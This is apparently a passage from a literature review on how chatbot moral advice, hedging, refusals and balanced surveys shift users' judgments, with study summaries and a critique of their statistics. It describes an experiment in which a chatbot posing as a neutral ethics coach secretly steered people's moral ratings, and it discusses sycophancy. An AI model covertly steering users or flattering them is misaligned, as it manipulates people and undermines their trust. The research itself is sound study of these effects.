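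Participants' own accounts are inconclusive. Those who read good reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink their answer, although their answers hadn't changed significantly more. Participants mostly said the advice hadn't affected their answer and rejected the idea that a chatbot's recommendation is itself a reason to change one's mind. This fits Krügel and colleagues' finding that people underestimate the influence of advice.

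The advice had a limited influence on people in these studies. Egoistic advice with good reasons moved them 18 points in the second study and about 10 in the third, and even a bare recommendation moved them 7. If the student who rated reporting her friend at 30 moved by 7 to 18 points, her rating would be between 37 and 48, still leaning towards keeping quiet. A hedge that removed all of the chatbot's influence would therefore change her rating by less than a fifth of the scale. It would matter more for someone who started near the midpoint, because a small change could reverse their decision.

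### Confidence in one's own judgment

A more forceful form of advice led about a third of people to switch sides. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) studied 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Participants judged both trolley dilemmas on a six-point scale and rated their confidence and the difficulty of the judgment. They then watched a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against their side, read the argument aloud and judged again.

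In the switch dilemma, 32% of participants reversed their judgment, compared with 37% in the bridge dilemma. The bridge result is hard to reconcile with Ikeda's suggestion that reasoned advice can't change judgments based on negative emotions. Perhaps people find it harder to dismiss an argument aimed at their own stated view from five perspectives than a few sentences of general advice.

These percentages probably overstate the effect of the argument itself. A move from 3 to 4 on the six-point scale counted as a reversal. Some participants might have changed their answers anyway, and the study had no control group that judged the dilemmas twice without reading a counterargument. An experimenter also reminded each participant of their first answer before showing them the AI's objection, which could have pressured them to change it.

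Neither trust in AI nor previous experience with chatbots predicted who would reverse their judgment. In both dilemmas, people who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it. Those who had been less confident in their judgment were also more likely to reverse it, but only in the switch dilemma. With 130 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect of trust.

Ikeda similarly found that people who generally struggle to make decisions and worry about getting them wrong were more likely to change their choice after advice, whether it came from ChatGPT or an expert. Trust in AI again made no significant difference. However, Ikeda measured change by asking people what they would have chosen without advice, and Krügel and colleagues' results suggest that people are bad at answering that question. Tamura and colleagues avoided this problem by recording people's first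 judgment before showing them the argument.

People's confidence in their own judgments doesn't fully explain how far they follow the advice. The older adults were more confident than the younger ones but shifted their judgments further in the switch dilemma. They also reversed their judgments somewhat more often (39% against 23% in the switch dilemma and 41% against 32% in the bridge dilemma), although the overall age difference was not statistically significant. In the bridge dilemma, older adults who reversed scored lower on most of the cognitive tests than those who didn't. Tamura and colleagues suggest that some older people may use the chatbot's argument to save mental effort. But only 9 of the 74 older adults had used a chatbot before, compared with 47 of the 56 younger ones, so unfamiliarity with chatbots could also explain the difference.

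These findings matter for hedging because some hedges describe the question as well as the chatbot's confidence. "This is a very hard case" might lead the student to find her own decision more difficult. If difficulty makes people more likely to change their minds, the hedge could leave her more open to whatever the chatbot recommends next. The studies show only that people who find a dilemma difficult change their minds more often, and none tested the effect of making a dilemma seem harder.

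### Whether the change lasts

Landes and colleagues suspect that the shifts in their studies were short-lived, because people seemed to defer to the recommendation without thinking much about the issue. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that a five-minute conversation can have an effect two weeks later.

In one experiment, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, on a scale from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot and then rated the act again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and secretly tried to change the rating. It encouraged leniency if the person had rated the act above 5 and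 strictness if they had rated it below 5. In the other four, it chatted about harmless topics such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

| | Before | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encouraged leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot encouraged strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
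| Chatbot discussed a neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate changes are better evidence of persuasion than the lasting ones. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people repeat them, even without any persuasion. To check for this, Teng and colleagues separately examined the high and low ratings of acts the chatbot hadn't discussed. These ratings hardly changed during the session. Over the following two weeks, the high ones fell significantly, while ratings of the acts for which the chatbot had encouraged leniency stayed about the same. Some of the difference between people's first ratings and their ratings two weeks later could therefore have appeared without persuasion.

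The effect also didn't clearly extend to punishment. Participants' views on how severely the person deserved punishment shifted slightly toward the chatbot's position right after the conversation, but after two weeks there was no significant overall difference from the neutral conversations.

The chatbot's instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and told it to avoid taking sides. They also told it never to reveal which way it was guiding the person, and to acknowledge when facts were uncertain. It influenced people by choosing which considerations to raise. For example, it encouraged strictness by asking about foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role, and leniency by asking about motives and pressure.

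In a conversation like this, the chatbot gives no verdict to hedge. It could admit uncertainty about every fact and still steer the user by asking mostly about the harm to honest students and rarely about the friend's circumstances. Hedging a verdict might shift authority from the verdict to the chatbot's choice of considerations, but this chatbot had that kind of influence from the start.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the one that talked about cats and dogs equally convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since someone could notice the attempt and still find the persuasive chatbot just as convincing.

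If the lasting effect is real, it may be because participants thought the issue through. Someone who spent five minutes discussing why a teacher might hit a student could remember the reasons long after forgetting the chatbot. That would be less troubling than deference in one respect, because she would hold the view for reasons she accepts. But someone else would have chosen those reasons to move her in a particular direction.

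### What the gap between trust and uptake means for hedges

In all three of Landes and colleagues' studies, the ratings and the changes in judgment came apart.

| Comparison | Which one people rated more highly | Which one moved people more |
|---|---|---|
| Philosopher or ChatGPT | Philosopher (reliability 57.6 against 51.1 out of 100) | No significant difference |
| Sensible or absurd earlier answers | Sensible (quality 30.5 against 0.6 on a scale from −50 to 50) | No significant difference |
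| Altruistic or egoistic advice from AdviceAI | Altruistic | Egoistic (22.2 against 14.8 points, ignoring direction) |
| Good reasons or none | Good reasons | No significant difference |
| No reasons or absurd ones | No reasons | No reasons |

Egoistic advice may have had a greater effect only because people had more room to move in that direction. In the third study, for example, the average participant was already well towards the altruistic end at the start. In the last row, people did follow the less trusted advice less, and this is the only comparison in which that advice was itself obviously defective.

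In four studies from Wolff's dissertation on moral advice, human and AI advisers were again about equally persuasive, but people who found the advice more helpful were more likely to revise their decisions. This may not conflict with the other results, because a user can find an answer helpful without trusting the chatbot that wrote it. People may also have called the advice helpful because it had changed their minds.

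If the student's opinion of the chatbot has little effect on how far she follows its advice, a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" might lower her trust without changing her uptake. This is an inference from studies that varied the adviser's identity, record and reasons, but not its expressed confidence. The wording did differ in places, since the absurd advice about the laptop described the sale as "definitely the best option", but nobody tested whether "definitely" mattered.

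The inference applies most directly to general warnings, such as a notice that chatbots can make mistakes. These warnings describe the source, and people in these experiments hardly adjusted their judgments to what they knew about the source, even when they had seen it recommend potted plants. A hedge in the answer instead qualifies the recommendation itself, and people might respond to it, since they did respond to obvious faults in the answer.

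How users respond would depend on whether they use something like the "good enough" check that Landes and colleagues propose. In the listener model from the theory section, a user with no prior leaning moves in proportion to how far the adviser's stated confidence is above 50%. Lowering that confidence from 95% to 75% reduces the movement by 44% if the user gives the adviser the same weight. With a pass-or-fail check, a user either accepts an answer and moves the full distance or rejects it and doesn't move. If 90% of users accepted the confident answer and 80% accepted the hedged one, the hedge would reduce average movement by only 11%. These invented percentages illustrate how a hedge that users plainly notice could have little effect on their judgments.

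Researchers could tell the two accounts apart by looking at how much each user's view changes, as well as the average change. If users respond in proportion to confidence, a hedge should make most of them change their views a little less. If they instead use a pass-or-fail check, a hedge should increase the number who don't change their views at all, while the others change theirs as much as they would have without it.

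The factual experiments give some reason to expect hedges to have more effect than this inference suggests. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges reduced agreement with the medical answers, but participants could search for the correct answer. Someone who wants help with a moral dilemma may have no comparable source to check. If Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl are right that advice offers a way out of the dilemma, she may follow it even when the chatbot says it isn't sure.

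## Experiments that vary an AI's confidence on matters of opinion and value

Wu and colleagues varied how sure an AI sounded about both facts and contested opinions, so their experiment comes closest to testing hedged moral advice. Hedged answers shifted people's views about a third less than plain ones. Answers with boosters (words that express certainty) also shifted views slightly less than plain ones, so removing boosters may not make an answer less influential. It is uncertain how far these results apply to moral advice, because many of the opinions weren't moral and the published analysis doesn't separate the effect of confidence on opinions from its effect on facts. Other researchers have studied an AI's manner in moral dilemmas, but they varied its emotion, warmth or conversational strategy rather than its confidence.

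### Hedged, plain and boosted answers

The 304 participants each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. The opinions came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite others to change their mind. After reading the AI's answer to each statement, participants said which side they thought the AI took, then gave a second rating, with their first still marked on the scale. They couldn't reply to the AI, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up.

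The answers came in three tones and two levels of detail, and every participant saw all six combinations. A short answer contained one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, while a detailed one contained at least two of each. The hedging was fairly heavy. It included "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which is close to a refusal, as well as "I'm not sure" and "It is not clear", which had somewhat different effects in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues. A lighter hedge such as "might" could have less effect.

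The plain answers are the model's default replies, which Wu and colleagues call "medium confidence". The last two rows of the table are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| | Hedged | Plain | Boosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the AI's side (points) | 10.6 | 15.6 | 13.2 |
| People's own rating of the AI's influence (0–100) | 56.7 | 63.1 | 61.9 |
| Responses that moved away from the AI's side | 22.7% | 17.6% | 17.5% |
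| Responses that misread the AI's side | 10.1% | 9.0% | 10.2% |

Plain and boosted answers both moved people significantly further than hedged ones. Only plain answers made people significantly more likely to switch sides, with odds about twice those for hedged answers. Boosted answers seem to have changed how strongly people held their views more than which view they held.

Hedges reduced the AI's influence in Wu and colleagues' experiment even though the participants, unlike those in the medical experiment, weren't supposed to check anything. This is a moderately encouraging sign that hedges can also reduce an AI's influence when it gives moral advice, which is hard to check.

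More detailed answers also moved people further, and the effect of tone didn't differ significantly between short and detailed answers. In the researchers' statistical model, changing a short hedged answer to a plain one increased the shift by 5.8 points. Keeping the hedge but adding facts and citations increased it by 3.7 points, nearly two-thirds as much. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that readers trusted longer explanations more.

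### Who moved

Whether an answer was hedged, plain or boosted made much more difference among people without firm views, those whose first rating was within 25 points of the midpoint. The student who rated reporting her friend at 30 would be in this group, since her rating is 20 points from the midpoint.

People who thought the AI disagreed with them also moved about 25 points further towards its side than those who thought it agreed, after the model adjusted for other differences. They had more room to move, since someone who already agrees can only become surer. The averages in the table combine people who moved a long way with people who hardly moved, so the student, who disagrees with the chatbot, would probably move further than any of those averages.

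Two studies of conversations with chatbots found similar patterns, though neither varied the chatbot's confidence. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people talk to chatbots that either consistently opposed or consistently supported their arguments. People changed their opinions more when the chatbot opposed them. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from political values. People with moderate views who were open to other people's arguments seemed the easiest to convince, while some with more extreme views held firm when the chatbot disagreed. Both studies suggest that hedging makes less difference when users are already committed to a view or already agree with the chatbot.

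### Why hedges sometimes push people away

People moved away from the side the AI had taken after 22.7% of hedged answers and about 17.5% of plain or boosted ones. Misreading can't explain the difference, because people misread the AI's side about as often after hedged answers (246 times) as after boosted ones (248 times). They moved away from it 553 times after hedged answers and 425 times after boosted ones.

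Wu and colleagues suggest that people dismiss hedged answers because expressions of doubt erode trust. But people may instead have trusted the answer and understood it as milder advice. For example, someone who rates reporting the friend at 90 might take a hedged verdict in favour of reporting to mean about 65, and lower her rating to 80. This counts as a 10-point move away from the AI's advice, although she has moved towards the weak support it expressed.

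The two explanations make different predictions. If people interpret hedges as sincere uncertainty, the additional shifts away from the AI's position should come mostly from those who already agreed with it and became less sure. If hedges cause distrust, people who disagreed should also become more opposed. The paper doesn't report shifts away separately for these groups at each level of confidence.

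The paper's figure for how often people moved away after boosted answers, 45.1%, appears to be wrong. It would mean that boosters drive people away twice as often as hedges do. But participants saw eight boosted answers each, or 2,432 in total, and moved away after 425 of them, which is 17.5%. The accompanying regression has a similar problem. According to the text, plain answers made people more likely to move away than hedged ones did, but the counts show the reverse. The coefficient is also identical to the one for switching sides, so this looks like a copying mistake. Wu and colleagues didn't mention a correction when they announced that a conference in June 2026 had accepted the paper.

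### Plain wording is the default

In this experiment, answers with boosters such as "clearly" and "undoubtedly" produced an average shift of 13.2 points, compared with 15.6 for plain answers. Wu and colleagues don't report a direct test of this difference, and a rough calculation from their standard errors puts it close to the usual threshold for significance. Boosters may not really weaken an answer, but there is no sign that developers worried about overconfident chatbots could reduce an answer's influence by removing them, and only adding hedges reduced it in this experiment.

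Wu and colleagues' medium answers expressed no doubt, so this result doesn't show that moderate doubt is the most persuasive tone. In a different experiment, players of the word game Codenames trusted a simulated language model most at "medium" uncertainty, where it openly expressed some doubt. A developer aiming for a moderate tone could therefore build quite different chatbots depending on which study they followed.

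Boosters may add little because people already take plain statements as confident, as Zhou and colleagues' trivia experiment suggested. A booster might also count against the AI when the opinion is contested. If the AI says a view from a debating forum is "undoubtedly" right, readers can tell that it is overconfident without knowing who is right, because they know people disagree about the view. This is speculation, because the paper doesn't compare boosters on factual claims with boosters on opinions.

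Unhedged wording also seems common when models deal with moral questions. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, examined the step-by-step reasoning of four models on 100 everyday dilemmas. In up to 72% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned no unknowns and contained no hedges before the model chose an action. When they instructed the models to consider who was affected, what might follow and what was uncertain before deciding, the figure fell to between 1% and 24%. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models choosing between patients for a transplant almost never expressed indecision, even when the task allowed it, whereas people often declined to choose in closely balanced cases. Neither study tested how users respond, and a final answer may contain hedges even when the reasoning doesn't. But if models' moral answers are usually unhedged by default, developers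 have to add hedging deliberately.

Another option is to leave the chatbot's wording alone and tell users more about the chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this on 60 UK policy issues, chosen because AI had been persuasive on them before. Before the conversation, some participants saw a card that disclosed that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and showed its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. A simpler card without the disclosure had only a small effect.

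The experiments by Landes and colleagues suggested that people hardly adjust their moral judgments to what they know about an adviser. The disclosure result suggests that they do adjust, at least on policy, when they learn that the adviser is trying to change their minds. Such disclosure may not help much with ordinary moral advice, because a chatbot usually has no instruction to persuade that it could disclose.

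### Facts, opinions and morals

People moved further on facts than on opinions, an average of 15.4 points compared with 10.9. Agreement with the AI rose by about 16 percentage points on both, from 63.3% to 80.0% on facts and from 50.0% to 65.2% on opinions. These similar gains understate the difference, because the AI opposed people's first answer on only 36.7% of the facts but on half of the opinions. As a share of those initial disagreements, the gains amount to 46% on facts and 30% on opinions.

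Even 30% is a substantial effect for one short answer. The experiment had no group that rated the opinions twice without reading an answer, so some people might have switched anyway. But random switching shouldn't produce much of a net gain, because the AI supported and opposed people equally often, so about as many would have switched away from its side as towards it.

The researchers assume in their main analysis that tone has the same effect on facts and opinions, which is the most important limitation for moral advice. Their statistical model includes terms for task and confidence, but no interaction between the two. Hedged answers moved people 5 points less than plain ones on average. That figure would be the same if hedges reduced the shift by 5 points on both kinds of statement, or by 10 points on one kind and none on the other.

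The AI's confidence may affect people differently on facts and opinions. People had more to gain from judging the AI's reliability on facts, because they earned a bonus for accuracy there and nothing for their opinions. But someone who is unsure about a contested issue may have little besides the AI's tone to judge how seriously to take its view. The researchers' data could help test this. Opinions account for half of the responses, so the margin of error would be about 40% larger than for the whole set, but a 5-point effect should still be detectable. Showing that the effects on facts and opinions differed from each other would be harder, unless the gap was large.

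Even a clear result for opinions wouldn't show how people respond to moral claims. Wu and colleagues chose opinions that were inoffensive, made sense without context and could reasonably go either way, but they didn't select for moral content. Someone who changes her mind about whether it is wrong to eat meat may feel that she has been doing something wrong, unlike someone who changes her mind about whether a film is overrated. That could make people hold on to moral views more firmly, or make them more grateful for guidance. Participants were also unusually well educated and comfortable with AI. About 85% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94% reported moderate or higher trust in AI.

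The experiment also can't show whether hedging improved anyone's judgment. The hedges were unrelated to how well supported the answers were, and the AI's factual claims were always correct, so if hedging reduced uptake of those claims, it led people to accept fewer true claims.

### Anger in moral dilemmas

No published experiment appears to have given people the same moral verdict and reasons from an AI in hedged, plain and boosted wording. Such an experiment wouldn't be difficult to run. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* used eight conditions, which combined two opposing verdicts, the presence or absence of an argument, and two named advisers. Writing the advice in three tones would make 24 conditions. With the 1,269 people who took part in the version published later, about 420 would see each tone, enough to detect a difference of roughly 10 percentage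 points in the share of people who followed the advice, but probably not a difference of 5.

The closest evidence from moral dilemmas concerns emotion. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Anger Speaks Louder?*, kept an AI's words the same and changed only the speech bubble around them. Participants considered two stories, each in two versions. In the first story, someone must either pay a ransom that would fund further violence or let the hostage die. In the second, someone must either betray a colleague to militants, who would execute him, or let a busload of strangers die.

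Participants made a decision and rated how certain they were. An AI assistant then argued against their decision in 30 to 35 words written by GPT-4o. One group saw the text in an ordinary bubble, one in an animated bubble that expressed anger, and one in a bubble that expressed sadness. Everyone then decided again. Of the 147 people who finished, the researchers left out five who hadn't perceived the intended emotion.

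The researchers measured certainty on a scale from −3 to 3 and calculated how far each person moved towards the opposite decision. Because the AI always disagreed with the person, this was also movement towards the AI's position.

| Speech bubble | Average movement towards the AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.34 |
| Sad | 0.45 |
| Angry | 0.81 |

The angry bubble moved people significantly further than either of the others. It moved them 0.47 points further than the ordinary bubble, or about 8% of the scale. Between 9% and 18% of people changed their original decision, depending on the scenario. The paper doesn't give these percentages for each bubble, so it isn't clear whether anger changed decisions or only made people less sure of them.

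An angry bubble may act as a wordless booster, since someone who is angry about an act presumably has few doubts that it is wrong. If so, the result conflicts with Wu and colleagues' finding that boosters added nothing to a plain answer. But anger also draws attention to the victims and puts social pressure on the reader, and either could have influenced people without making the AI seem more certain. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask participants how sure the AI seemed, or combine an angry bubble with a hedged text. The second test would also show whether a chatbot's manner can override its stated doubt, as might happen when a voice assistant says "I'm not sure" in a disapproving tone.

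People's impressions again did not match how the AI affected them. The bubbles did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI. Men said the angry AI had influenced their moral thinking more than the sad one, while women said the sad AI had influenced them more than the ordinary one. But Zhang and colleagues report that anger affected men's and women's certainty in the same way.

### Warm and competent styles

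The effect of an AI's manner can depend on the stakes. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China, most of them young, urban and well educated. Participants first spent about six minutes talking to a chatbot about stress. Some talked to a warm chatbot that used emojis, and others to a formal, efficient one, a style the researchers call competent.

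Participants then read a moral dilemma that involved either a risk of death or a lesser harm. The chatbot either recommended causing a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or refused to cause harm at all. Participants rated how trustworthy the chatbot was, how capable it was of deliberate moral choice, and how much it could feel or express concern for others.

People tended to see the warm chatbot as more trustworthy and more concerned when the stakes were low, but they attributed more moral capacity to the competent one when lives were at risk, particularly if it recommended the trade-off. Zhang thinks people facing a grave decision may expect careful reasoning, clear explanations and a sense of accountability.

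A formal answer can contain plenty of hedges, so a competent style isn't necessarily a confident one. But if people judge a chatbot's manner by whether it suits the occasion, they may judge its hedges the same way. "I'm not sure" might sound thoughtful when someone asks whether to return an unwanted gift, but evasive when a life depends on the answer. Or people might welcome doubt most when a mistake would be grave. Zhang and Zhao hope to study how AI should communicate uncertainty, and comparing low-stakes and high-stakes questions would be a good start.

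Their results are about impressions, which are a poor guide to uptake, and they didn't measure whether anyone adopted the chatbot's recommendation.

### Advisers that keep the question open

A hedge is usually a few words in an answer that otherwise argues for a verdict, but an adviser could express doubt throughout the conversation. In *Staying with the Uncertainty*, Greco, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing this, which they call perspective-multiplying, tension-preserving and process-reflecting.

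In the copied-essay case, a perspective-multiplying adviser might ask how the teacher and the other students would see the situation. A tension-preserving adviser might keep returning to the conflict between fairness and loyalty without resolving it. A process-reflecting adviser might ask the student how she is making up her mind. The researchers compared these advisers with three others: an ordinary adviser, one that tried to persuade, and one that tried to please.

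The users in these conversations were language models playing characters. They discussed an ethical dilemma with the adviser and filled in questionnaires before and after. The strategies for sustaining uncertainty differed in the quality of engagement they produced but not in how much the simulated users revised their positions.

If that held for people, measures of uptake would miss most of such an adviser's effect. The student might start at 30, consider her classmates' point of view for the first time, and finish at 30 with a much better understanding of her reasons. Her belief shift would be zero, and she would not have deferred to anyone, which is what people who worry about moral deference want.

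A simulated user may not react to doubt as a person would, and the simulations also differed from one another. When simulating the spread of human opinion on a dilemma, openly available models produced characters who disagreed with one another, while closed models produced characters who each hedged. Both methods can give the same average, but a group of firm characters could react quite differently to an adviser than a group of undecided ones. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people with firm views moved less and responded less to tone than people near the midpoint. Results also depended on how the characters were described. Those described in a narrative revised their beliefs more realistically, while those described in plain declarations better captured the initial range of opinions.

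Real users might also lose patience. A student who asks whether to report her friend, and gets another question each time, can ask a different chatbot. In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system, even though it had given them answers.

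## Studies of AI answers that decline to take a side

A non-committal answer, unlike a hedged verdict, doesn't show which way the chatbot leans, but the few relevant studies suggest that it can still affect the user. In one small experiment on moral dilemmas, people became more confident in their first choice after talking to a chatbot that left the decision to them. Their confidence rose nearly as much as that of people whose chatbot praised their choice. The research on refusals mostly concerns factual questions, and the research on balanced answers mostly concerns politics, so neither applies directly to moral advice.

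### Refusals

People dislike refusals more than wrong answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 American adults rate an AI's responses to 18 factual questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some answers were correct and others were plausible but wrong. Four of the five groups also saw two or four refusals, worded "I'm unable to answer that question" or something very similar. In two of these groups, the AI explained that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

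People were about two points less satisfied with refusals than with answers, on a scale from 1 to 5. They preferred wrong answers to refusals, although they rated them as less accurate than correct answers. The table shows how satisfied they were with the refusals.

| | Two refusals in 18 | Four refusals in 18 |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Reason given | 1.91 | 1.41 (increase not significant) |

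Explaining a refusal made it more acceptable only when refusals were rare, and it made no difference which of the two reasons people saw. Nahar and colleagues warn that if developers train models on ratings like these, the models may learn to guess in cases where they should decline to answer. If people dislike refusals on moral questions as much as they disliked these, the same kind of training would push chatbots towards giving moral verdicts.

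The study found no sign that refusing some questions made the AI's other answers more credible, though refusals could suggest that it answers only when sure. People whose AI sometimes refused rated its other answers no more accurate than people whose AI never refused did, and thought it no more confident in them. Refusals didn't hurt the AI's reputation much either, since the groups gave it similar overall ratings.

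People with a strong need for cognitive closure, who prefer definite answers to uncertainty, were an exception. They rated the systems that refused about 0.4 points lower than the one that never did. They were also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If the same is true of moral advice, users who want a definite verdict may also be worse at judging whether it is a good one.

Other studies also found that people prefer refusals with some explanation. Nahar and colleagues summarise a study by Wester and colleagues (2024), which found that brief denials frustrated people more than informative ones and seemed less useful, appropriate and relevant. Nahar and colleagues also cite a study that found users strongly penalised refusals on ethical grounds. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that users generally prefer refusals that offer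 explanations and alternatives.

These findings all concern what people like, and they don't show what users do after a refusal. Participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues couldn't rephrase the question or look for an answer elsewhere. The nearest evidence comes from the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people searched the internet more often after a first-person hedge. A student who gets no opinion on the copied essay could ask a teacher, which might be better for her than a verdict. She could also ask one chatbot after another until she gets an answer. The other chatbots' caution would then have led her to take advice from the least cautious one.

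She could also infer a verdict from the refusal itself. *Longitudinal Monitoring* notes that refusals embed moral judgments, because models refuse partly to uphold ethical standards. Suppose the student asks whether she may search her friend's laptop, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it would be wrong. She believes that the chatbot refuses 60% of questions about wrongful acts and 20% of questions about harmless ones. If it refuses, her estimate should rise to

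(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

The refusal has changed her view considerably, even though the chatbot gave no verdict. These percentages are invented, and the effect depends on when the user believes the chatbot refuses to answer. If she thinks it refuses all questions about friends, or is equally likely to refuse whether or not the act is wrong, she learns nothing from the refusal about the laptop case.

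Stock wording could encourage this kind of inference. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study that classifies refusals, 72% of GPT-4o's 144 unexplained refusals used the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Some of the study's questions were about weapons and violent crime. A user who gets the same sentence when she asks about her friend may conclude that asking was improper. Newer models vary their refusals more and tend to give reasons, so users have less to guess at.

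### Balanced surveys

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* tested three chatbots in conversations about US defence spending. One was neutral, with instructions to ask balanced questions about the military budget and avoid persuading the user. Another argued for less spending, and the third argued for more. Participants rated their preference from 1 (substantially decrease spending) to 8 (substantially increase it) before and after the conversation. The last column of the table is calculated from the percentages the paper reports for each political group.

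| Chatbot | People | Average change | Kept their first rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for less spending | 99 | −0.44 | 47% |
| Neutral | 122 | −0.25 | 66% |
| Argued for more spending | 115 | +0.18 | 44% |

The neutral chatbot group's average differed significantly from that of the group whose chatbot argued for more spending, but not from that of the group whose chatbot argued for less. This doesn't establish that the neutral chatbot nudged people towards cuts, because the change within the neutral group wasn't significant and no group rated spending twice without talking to a chatbot.

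The neutral group's figures are also hard to reconcile. According to the percentages, 24 people raised their rating and only 17 lowered it. For the average change to be −0.25, those 17 would need to have lowered their ratings by more than three points each, but the paper describes mostly one- or two-point changes in this group. Either the average or the percentages may be wrong, so this study is weak evidence that a neutral chatbot steers people.

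Some conservative participants became confrontational with the neutral chatbot, which the researchers attributed to its refusal to align with the participants' views. Other participants changed their minds after comparing defence with other priorities. One went from 7 to 5, explaining that it was important to consider education and public health. These topics may have come from the chatbot or from the survey, which also asked about spending on schools.

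*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) studied a chatbot that 331 people in Germany used to prepare for the 2024 European Parliament election. The chatbot explained the parties' positions and asked users what they thought of ten policy statements. Only the 39% who responded to all ten also got a ranking of the parties, which is close to a verdict.

Most users found the chatbot balanced, and only about 12% thought it favoured some parties. But the odds of seeing more bias rose by a factor of 1.32 with each step to the right on an 11-point political scale, so they were about four times as high for someone at 8 as for someone at 3. The chatbot may have leaned left, or people on the right may have expected it to. A balanced moral answer could also seem biased to some users, since people who disagree about loyalty may also disagree about what counts as a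 fair summary of the case for it.

Participants more often said that the chatbot had reinforced their opinions than that it had challenged them. One interviewee had accepted its recommendations at face value but, after a reminder that it could be inaccurate, realised that it had echoed their opinions and never disagreed. The study had no comparison group, so it could not rule out that reading party leaflets might reinforce people's opinions just as much. Some users did reconsider. One described reading both sides of an argument and asking themselves which mattered more.

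### How an answer without a verdict can steer

The student might use a balanced survey to decide whether to report her friend. She gives each consideration it mentions the weight it has for her, then adds up the weights. Her weights might be as follows, with positive numbers in favour of reporting.

| Consideration | Weight |
|---|---|
| Fairness to the other students | +4 |
| Honesty towards the teacher | +3 |
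| The friendship | −5 |
| The risk of a harsh punishment | −3 |

The survey from the first section mentions fairness, the friendship and the punishment, so her total is 4 − 5 − 3 = −4, and she keeps quiet. If the survey had mentioned the teacher instead of the punishment, the total would have been 4 + 3 − 5 = +2, and she would have reported her friend. Both surveys cover both sides and recommend nothing. They change which considerations she thinks about, but not how much each one matters to her.

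Leaving out a consideration has this effect only if she doesn't think of it herself. She is unlikely to forget the friendship, so omitting it would make little difference, but she might well forget the teacher. Selection probably has the most influence when people have given a question little thought or when the important considerations are easy to miss.

The survey also limits her comparison to two options, reporting and keeping quiet, although she could first give her friend the chance to own up. This third option might be better than either, but she wouldn't find it by weighing the other two, however carefully.

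Length and wording can favour a side too. Wu and colleagues found that adding facts and citations to an answer made it more persuasive, so a survey that gives two sentences to friendship and a detailed paragraph to fairness may not have a balanced effect. A survey may also favour one side if it says that reporting the friend "would" be fair but keeping quiet "might" honour the friendship, because it hedges only the second claim. The order of the arguments could also matter if the user gives more weight to the last one.

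Finally, "thoughtful people come down on both sides" is itself a claim, and it can mislead. If nine out of ten people would report her, an answer that gives both sides equal standing makes the question look much closer than it is. In the listener model from the theory section, if a user takes such an answer to mean 50% and gives it a weight of 0.4, their confidence would fall from 0.9 to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, so the chatbot's refusal to take a side would have made the user less sure of a view that nearly everyone shares.

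Two experiments show that emphasis can change people's judgments. In the defence-spending study, the two persuasive chatbots gave the same facts but framed them around different values, and their users' ratings moved 0.63 points apart on average. Teng and colleagues' chatbot changed users' moral ratings by raising some considerations and not others. In both studies, however, researchers instructed the chatbots to steer people. An ordinary balanced answer might do so by accident, and perhaps less consistently in one direction.

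This kind of influence is hard for users to notice. If an AI tells a student "you should report her," the student can see the claim and disagree with it. If the AI only lists considerations, she weighs them and reaches a conclusion herself, so she has little reason to suspect that a different list would have led her to the opposite conclusion.

### Handing the decision back

A chatbot can also tell the user that the decision is hers. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, class this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of AI to tell users what they want to hear. They draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the social value that people try to protect in conversation. They distinguish active sycophancy, which protects the user's wish for approval by agreeing with and praising her, from passive sycophancy, which protects her wish for autonomy by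 withholding disagreement and stressing that the choice is hers alone.

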